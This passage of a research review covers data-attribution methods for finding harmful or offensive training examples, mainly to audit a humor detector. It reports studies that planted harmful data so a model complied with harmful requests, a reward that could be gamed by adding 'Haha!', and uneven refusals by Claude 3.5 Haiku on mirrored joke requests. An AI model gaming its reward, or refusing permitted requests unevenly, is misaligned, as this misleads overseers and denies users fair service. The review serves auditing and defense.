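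Human annotators checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original data, where no labels had been switched, and judged 47 of them mislabeled. This is more convincing than finding planted errors, but how much it shows depends on how many unflagged comparisons the annotators would also have judged mislabeled, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If short answers always win in the validation set, the method may also flag training comparisons where the longer answer really was better.

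A humor audit could borrow the idea of a purpose-built validation set. The auditor could collect offensive texts that aren't jokes, label them "not humorous", and look for the training examples that most raise the loss on them. In the worked example, the offensive joke has a gradient product of −0.197 with an offensive non-joke, while the pure pun scores zero. The examples with the most negative products are therefore the ones that lead the detector to treat offense as humor. This addresses the concern much more directly than finding the examples that support the detector's predictions on ordinary jokes.

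### Why long answers produce noisy scores

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, looked for training examples that had taught a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. They found that the obvious method, ranking training examples by their influence on a harmful answer from the chatbot, works poorly when the answer is long.

The gradient for a language model's answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens (words or word pieces). Harmful tokens tend to have larger gradients than neutral ones, but there are far fewer of them, so the neutral tokens can outweigh them in the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10 harmful tokens adds 3 units in a "harmful" direction and each of 190 neutral tokens adds 1 unit in an unrelated "ordinary prose" direction, for totals of 30 and 190. A training example whose gradient points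 purely in the harmful direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the answer, while one whose gradient points purely in the ordinary prose direction has 0.99. With 10 neutral tokens instead of 190, the similarities would be 0.95 for the harmful example and 0.32 for the ordinary prose.

Pan and colleagues therefore used known harmful training examples as the target instead of the chatbot's own answers. Their method, DABUF, works as follows:

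1. Screen the training data with Llama Guard, which flagged fewer than 200 of over 40,000 examples.
2. Have people check the flagged examples and keep only the harmful ones.
3. Rank all training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the combined gradient of the confirmed examples.
4. Remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

For short outputs, as in their test on gender bias, they skipped the first two steps and used the model's outputs directly.

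The confirmed examples also contain many neutral words. The 2026 ICML version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses this with a new method, DRA, which reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the target and the training examples. It also extends the diagnosis from gradients to the model's internal states. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the poor results of parameter-gradient methods to noise, and trace harmful outputs through gradients of the internal representations instead.

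This problem mostly affects text generation. A classifier's loss depends on a single label, so there is no long output to obscure the signal. Neutral words in the input can still matter, as "end" did in the toxicity detector that Yeh and colleagues studied.

### Attribution against moderation classifiers

A developer may not need attribution if a moderation model can find harmful training examples by reading them. Pan and colleagues compared attribution with moderation models on 41,573 harmless conversations mixed with a small number of harmful ones. In one version, they added 97 harmful answers, about 0.23% of the data (they report below 0.025%, apparently by mistake). They also added 127 safe answers to harmful requests, which are easy to confuse with the harmful examples. After training on this mix, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to about 93% of 30 new harmful requests, significantly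 more than after training on the harmless conversations alone.

DABUF beat the best existing methods by up to 7.5% at finding the harmful examples and by 44.1% at finding gender bias. Both gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every harmful example ranks above every harmless one. The gain on gender bias makes sense because moderation models detect fixed categories of harm, which may not cover a sentence that assumes a nurse is a woman. The gain on harmful examples is harder to credit to attribution, because DABUF started from harmful training examples that Llama Guard and human reviewers had already found.

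Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer than models retrained on data filtered with the competing methods. But the two test sets had only 30 and 20 requests, so one answer changes the result by about 3 or 5 percentage points.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison as part of *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 harmful examples, drawn from one of three sources at a time, into 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to harmful requests, such as refusals. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for two Llama models. A random ranking would score about 0.01 or less.

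| Method | 1 billion parameters | With refusals added | 8 billion parameters | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | not run | not run |

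LESS, which Pan and colleagues also built on, compares the directions of compressed gradients after adjusting them for how the Adam optimizer updates the model's weights. In both Llama models, comparing internal representations worked better than LESS and every other gradient method. EK-FAC was too computationally demanding for the larger model.

The moderation models' results didn't depend on which chatbot was trained on the data, and the refusals barely lowered the best models' scores. WildGuard scored 0.83 without refusals and 0.82 with them, and Llama Guard scored 0.78 and 0.77. OpenAI's moderation service did much worse, at 0.27 and 0.25. So for kinds of harm that a good moderation model already covers, running that model on the training data is simpler and more reliable than ranking the data by influence.

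The refusals were hard to separate from the harmful examples because they resemble them in topic and style. In a humor detector, the counterpart of a refusal is an offensive text labeled "not humorous". Such a text shares many words with offensive jokes, but its label makes its gradient point the other way, so influence scores should separate it from those jokes better than they separate refusals from harmful answers. Harmless jokes about women would be harder to tell apart from sexist ones because they have the same subject and label.

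Cosine similarity probably works better than the plain gradient product for classifiers too, where examples with unusually large gradients can also top many lists of influential examples.

### Finding harmful text and predicting its effect

Representation similarity can succeed without measuring influence. Li and colleagues compared it with LoRIF by retraining GPT-2 on random subsets of its training data. LoRIF's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.01 for representation similarity. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters for one extra step on the examples that each method ranked highest for a given answer. LoRIF's examples raised the probability of that answer about seven times as much as those chosen by representation similarity.

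A method can therefore be good at finding texts that look harmful and nearly useless for predicting what the model would do if it had been trained without them. DATE-LM's test measures how well a method finds such texts, but an audit of whether a classifier relies on offensive examples requires predicting the effect of removing them.

LoRIF's predictions were also informative about the effect of removing a single training example. Averaged over 50 training runs, their correlation with the measured effects was 0.40, whereas Bae and colleagues found near-zero correlations for retraining from scratch. Averaging probably helped. GPT-2 also started from the same pretrained parameters each time, as a BERT-based detector would, which may have helped too.

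In a case study on safety auditing, LoRIF found a harmful training example that a search by text similarity had missed. Attribution can therefore find examples that such a search misses, but one case doesn't show how often it does. The rankings still need human review. A language model judged LoRIF's top result for 1,000 random queries on each of two large models, and rated 16% to 18% of the results completely irrelevant and only 33% to 39% closely related to the query.

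Jiao and colleagues found that simple baselines also do worse when they can't rely on shared wording. In a fact-tracing task, they replaced names in the training texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google", so that the correct source no longer contained the same name as the query. The best gradient methods then clearly beat word matching on all three models, but on the largest they only tied with representation similarity at placing sources in the top 50 results. A humor audit could likewise replace the words that an offensive training joke shares with the test joke and check whether the training joke keeps its rank.

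### When harm is spread through the training data

For the comparisons with moderation classifiers, researchers planted a few harmful examples among harmless conversations. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied the toxicity that a model picks up from ordinary web text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, removed the documents that most increased its tendency to write toxic text, and retrained it from scratch.

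Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but worsened the model's perplexity, the usual measure of how well it predicts text, by 21% and made it 13% less accurate on a language test. One reason is that the top-ranked documents often scored highly because of punctuation and words like "the".

IF-Guide changes both the scoring and the use of the scores. To cancel out common words, it subtracts each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. It then favors documents with many high-scoring tokens, selects those tokens and their immediate neighbors, and stops at 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting them, it trains the model with the loss

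−(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ · (sum of log p over the selected tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, and λ is set to 1. Lowering this loss makes ordinary tokens more likely and the selected ones less likely.

This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of 10 compared with ordinary training, and by up to a factor of 3 compared with standard methods for making models less toxic. Combining it with those methods reduced toxicity by a factor of 10 to 30. The scores can also come from a different model than the one that uses them. Scoring the billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one graphics card, while a smaller model took 7.5 hours and still picked useful tokens.

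Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the toxic reference texts and to grade the results. Because Detoxify treats profanity as toxic whatever its purpose, some of the improvement may come from less swearing rather than less contempt. As with rewriting training examples, reducing toxicity this way doesn't prove that the selected tokens caused the original toxicity.

The subtraction has a direct counterpart in a classifier, but the penalty does not, because a classifier learns one label per text instead of predicting every word. An auditor of a humor detector could compute each training example's average influence toward "humorous" on offensive non-jokes, then subtract its average influence toward "humorous" on similar but inoffensive non-jokes. A joke with averages of 6 and 5 would score 1, while a joke with averages of 3 and 0 would score 3. The first joke probably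 pushes the detector toward calling everything humorous, and the second mainly affects how it treats offense.

*Concept Influence* replaces the test texts with a direction that represents a concept in the model's internal states. For a humor detector, that could be the direction that separates offensive from inoffensive texts.

A related approach has worked on a problem that researchers had not deliberately introduced. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines OLMo 2 7B, a language model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after training on comparisons between answers. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to find the comparisons responsible. Filtering these out and retraining the model significantly reduced the behavior. The target was still a chatbot's behavior, but the training data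 had the same form as a reward model's. The result shows that removing harmful examples can work when they are concentrated enough to find.

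## What an audit can support before deployment

A humor detector only labels texts. If it relies on offense, the harm depends on how the developer uses the labels, so an audit should start from the planned use.

### How reliance on offense could cause harm

When asked for a joke, an assistant might write ten candidates and tell the one that the detector scores as most likely to be humorous. Suppose each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being offensive. If offense doesn't affect the ranking, the assistant tells an offensive joke 10% of the time. If the detector always ranks offensive jokes above harmless ones, the assistant tells an offensive joke whenever any of the ten is offensive, which happens about 65% of the time.

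Developers can also use a humor score as a training reward, which could teach a language model to write more offensive jokes. *HumorGen* (2026) describes joke-writing language models trained on other models' rankings, so a bias in the judging models could pass into the jokes.

A flawed reward doesn't always have this effect. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to be good-humored in office conversations. Part of its reward was the probability that a second model would respond with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically raised this probability several hundredfold, so Larson hid laughter words from the second model. A few emoji still got through and raised the score, but the trained model hardly ever used them. Larson didn't measure offense.

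A humor detector could also cause harm in moderation. If a platform removed insults but made an exception for jokes, a detector that treats insults as a sign of humor would cause it to leave abuse up. Meaney and colleagues note that people can use humor to mask hateful content.

Current models miss some harmful jokes. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, had models classify 2,000 English jokes as harmful or safe. GPT-5.2 caught 90% of the openly harmful jokes and 88% of the implicitly harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 57% and 65%, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 47% and 31%. Some of these misses may be disagreements about the definition of harmful, which covers any sexual or violent theme that could cause discomfort. The test included no harmful texts other than jokes, so it doesn't show whether the humor caused the misses.

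### Whether funnier machine jokes are more offensive

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes. The original punchlines relied on stereotypes, but the openings were neutral. Each model wrote five punchlines per opening. A scoring model trained on Reddit votes rated how funny the results were, and a language model rated how stereotypical and toxic they were.

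Among the highest-scoring punchlines for each opening, the average humor score was 0.834 for jokes without stereotypes, 0.869 for subtle stereotypes and 0.891 for strong ones. The average also rose with toxicity, from 0.844 to 0.900. When a language model judged the humor instead, it rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes.

Because the models wrote several punchlines for the same opening, Dogra and colleagues suggest that adding a stereotype causes the higher score. But the averages use only one punchline per opening, so they largely compare different openings. The toxicity ratings are also uncertain, since a specialized classifier flagged 71% of the jokes as toxic, about twice the share that the language model flagged.

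Dogra and colleagues also used human ratings of satirical headlines written by three other models. Among GPT-4's headlines, 21% of those that people found funny contained stereotypes (8 of 39), compared with 9% of the rest (5 of 55). For the three models together, the counts work out to 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 others, a difference that could still be due to chance.

Human raters in HaHackathon found offensive jokes slightly less funny than other jokes. A preference for offensive jokes may therefore come from the automatic judges, or from the Reddit users whose votes trained one of them.

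Instructing the models to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced the share of stereotypical jokes from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for another. Toxicity fell by only one or two percentage points.

Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) found a more mixed pattern when they audited 600 images for *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*. When ChatGPT made images "funnier", stereotypical portrayals of age, body weight and visual impairment became more prominent, but racial and gender minorities appeared less often, according to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*. An audit that covers only one group could therefore miss the problem or misjudge its direction.

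### Choosing a response

Li and colleagues suggest correcting or discarding offensive examples if an audit finds that a detector relies on them. The right choice depends on how offense and humor overlap in the training data. The table uses an invented set of 1,000 texts. Of the 100 offensive texts, 95 are jokes, and of the 900 others, 405 are jokes.

| Training data | Share of offensive texts labeled humorous | Share of other texts labeled humorous |
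|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 45% |
| 300 inoffensive jokes added | 95% | 59% |
| 90 offensive non-jokes added | 50% | 45% |
| 95 offensive jokes removed | 0% (of 5 texts) | 45% |
| 95 offensive jokes relabeled | 0% (of 100 texts) | 45% |

Rebalancing with offensive non-jokes is the best response for a detector used in moderation, because it gives the detector direct examples of insults that aren't jokes. This requires collecting more of these texts. Balancing the data with the five it already contains would mean weighting each 19 times as heavily, and the detector might memorize them.

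Adding inoffensive jokes to the training data makes offense a weaker sign that a text is a joke, but nearly every offensive text in the data is still a joke. Adding these jokes is better suited to a detector that has trouble with a harmless subject, such as jokes about women that don't insult them.

Removing the offensive jokes makes sense when there are few of them and the detector will rarely be used on offensive text. It leaves the detector almost no offensive examples to learn from, so its response to an insult may depend mainly on pretraining. Removing examples often had small effects in earlier experiments, so the developer has to retrain the detector and check whether its behavior changed.

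Relabeling is right when a label is wrong, as with veiled offense labeled "harmless". A sexist joke labeled "humorous" usually has the correct label, because the HaHackathon raters judged whether the author meant to be funny. Changing the label to "not humorous" turns the task into recognizing jokes that an assistant is allowed to tell. If the developer wants that, all offensive jokes need the new label, not only the influential ones, because otherwise the detector learns from contradictory examples.

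Rewriting a joke keeps its format and removes the insult. This works only if the joke is still funny afterward, which rules out many jokes whose only point is the insult. Swapping the gender words is easier, but the joke is still contemptuous.

A separate offense filter can block offensive jokes whatever their cause, including pretraining, without any change to the humor detector. But a biased detector tends to select the jokes that the filter misses. If the filter catches 90% of the offensive jokes in the example with ten candidates, about 1% of the jokes told would be offensive with a neutral ranking, and nearly 10% would be if the detector always put offensive jokes first. An assistant therefore needs both a filter and a less biased ranking.

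### The case against removing all offensive text

The argument for removing offensive text from training data is that a language model trained to predict toxic text learns to write it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic, and describes training on filtered data as one of the most promising remedies in earlier experiments. But filtering can remove examples a model needs to learn to recognize offensive text.

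In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They used Perspective API to filter out toxic documents, then fine-tuned each model to recognize toxicity. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxicity. Removing the 8% of documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores produced the best recognition.

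Filtering also affected unrelated abilities. Removing the most toxic 14% of documents lowered question-answering performance by an average of 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller amount of data may explain this loss.

Removing toxic text from the training data can reduce a model's toxic writing much more than its ability to recognize toxicity. In a related experiment, removing books lowered a combined measure of toxic writing by 6.2% and toxicity recognition by 1.3%. Books contain a lot of text that Perspective scores as toxic. The developer of an assistant might accept that tradeoff, but the developer of a toxicity detector probably would not.

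Filters can also remove harmless texts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that word lists remove harmless discussions of slurs. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which removing toxic training data marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A humor detector trained on data filtered this way would have few harmless jokes by or about these groups to learn from. Using human offense scores instead of word lists reduces this risk, and counting the removed texts by group and dialect would reveal some of the remaining risk.

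Some toxic pretraining data may even make a model easier to detoxify later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to some of the training sets while keeping the amount of filtered text the same. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for text the models generated from one of the two sets of prompts.

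| Treatment after pretraining | Filtered web text only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on comparisons of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal states away from a direction associated with toxicity. It probably has a greater effect because models trained on some toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, so steering can reduce it with less effect on everything else. Probes also recognized toxicity more accurately in the models trained with the forum posts.

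The benefit depends on the later treatment, because without it the toxic data made the model worse. With more than 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on toxic data. The experiment used small models and only two training runs for each mixture, so the best share of toxic data may differ for a larger model.

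Developers can also keep toxic text and mark it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding a toxicity score or a short description to training texts so that users can later prompt for nontoxic text. Developers could similarly train a humor detector with each text's offense score as an extra input, then fix that score at a low value when the detector is in use, but this would need testing.

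These results concern pretraining on billions of words, and removing 100 jokes from a small labeled set is unlikely to have such broad effects. They are more relevant to choosing a pretrained model, since a model trained on the most heavily filtered data may be a poor basis for a detector that has to recognize offense.

### What a negative result leaves open

A detector may still rely on offensiveness even if its most influential training examples are no more offensive than average. Attribution can miss this reliance if offensive examples have small gradients, if the model learned the reliance in pretraining, or if the influence ranking is inaccurate.

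A developer can check how informative a negative result is by running the audit on a detector with a known fault. The developer would train a copy on data where nearly all offensive texts are jokes, then confirm with new texts that it classifies insults as humor. If the audit finds no excess of offensive texts among the influential training examples for this copy either, its negative result for the real detector is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If it does find an excess, the developer can repeat the test with weaker associations between offensiveness and humor to see how small a problem the audit can detect.

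Even a sensitive audit covers only the kinds of offense that its scores measure and its test texts contain. A classifier that passes an audit for sexist jokes may still rely on jokes about disability. A later change in the training data or the base model also requires a new audit.

### Tests on new texts

Tests on new texts directly measure how a detector responds to offensive language, without access to its training data or parameters. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, groups short texts by what they test, such as negated insults, replies that challenge hate speech, and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. The results show which kinds of text a detector gets wrong and which groups those texts concern.

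In a 2025 test, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five companies' moderation systems. They found that the systems often relied on identity words, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Attribution is supposed to reveal this kind of spurious signal, but they found it using only queries.

An even simpler test is to swap words in the prompt. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used 80 templates asking for a joke from one kind of person about another, then exchanged the two identities. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 67.5 percentage points more often when asked for a wealthy person's joke about a poor person than for the reverse. For Grok 4, the difference was only 3.8 points. The test can't show whether such a gap comes from training data or from deliberate safety training. It also can't show whether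 the gap is unfair, since many people consider jokes about the less powerful worse.

A useful test set for a humor detector would have groups of four texts: a harmless joke, an offensive version of it, a harmless statement and an offensive version of that. For example, the statement "The manager missed the deadline" could become "The manager missed the deadline because women can't plan." If the detector gives offensive statements a higher humor probability than their harmless versions, that matters most in moderation, while the same difference between jokes matters most in ranking. People should check that each edit changes the offensiveness without changing how funny the text is meant to be.

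Developers should run these tests first, then use attribution to look for the cause of any problem they find. If the detector responds to offense, and offensive examples are unusually influential, the developer has a list of training texts to examine and a reason to try a retraining test. If it responds to offense but the influential examples look ordinary, pretraining is one possible source, and adding offensive non-jokes or a filter makes more sense than deleting jokes. If offensive examples are influential but the detector doesn't respond to offense in a broad set of new texts, the examples may rank high because of their format or topic, and deleting them could do more harm than good.

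Attribution can reveal cues that a test suite misses because nobody thought to test for them. An auditor who reads the influential training examples may suspect that a detector treats a particular dialect as funny, and can then write new texts to test that idea.

### Access, cost and protection for raters

An influence audit needs the training texts with their labels, the model's parameters, and software that can compute gradients. Outsiders usually have none of these for a commercial service, although they can train a student model to imitate it. Tests on new texts need only the service's output and cost little. Microsoft's service charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls when Hartmann and colleagues compared prices, so testing 10,000 texts would have cost $4.

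The influence scores and retraining runs for a detector as small as the one in the humor study take less than a day in total on one graphics card. Testing the effect of pretraining data takes much more computation. Each 1-billion-parameter model in the 4chan experiment took up to 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so two runs for each of six mixtures would take up to 2,304 processor-hours.

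The audit also needs people to read offensive text. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of severe mental health problems among outsourced content moderators, some of whom earn as little as $1.80 an hour. An audit is smaller than a content moderation operation, but it deliberately gives reviewers the worst texts first.

The workload per rater can vary widely. Meaney and colleagues spread their ratings over 1,821 people, who gave informed consent and rated 111 texts each on average. In *Harm or Humor*, seven volunteers each labeled all 10,207 texts, images and videos. Auditors should warn raters about the content, pay them properly, limit how much they read in a day, and let them skip texts or stop without losing pay. Auditors can also reuse existing offense scores so that people don't have to read the same jokes again.
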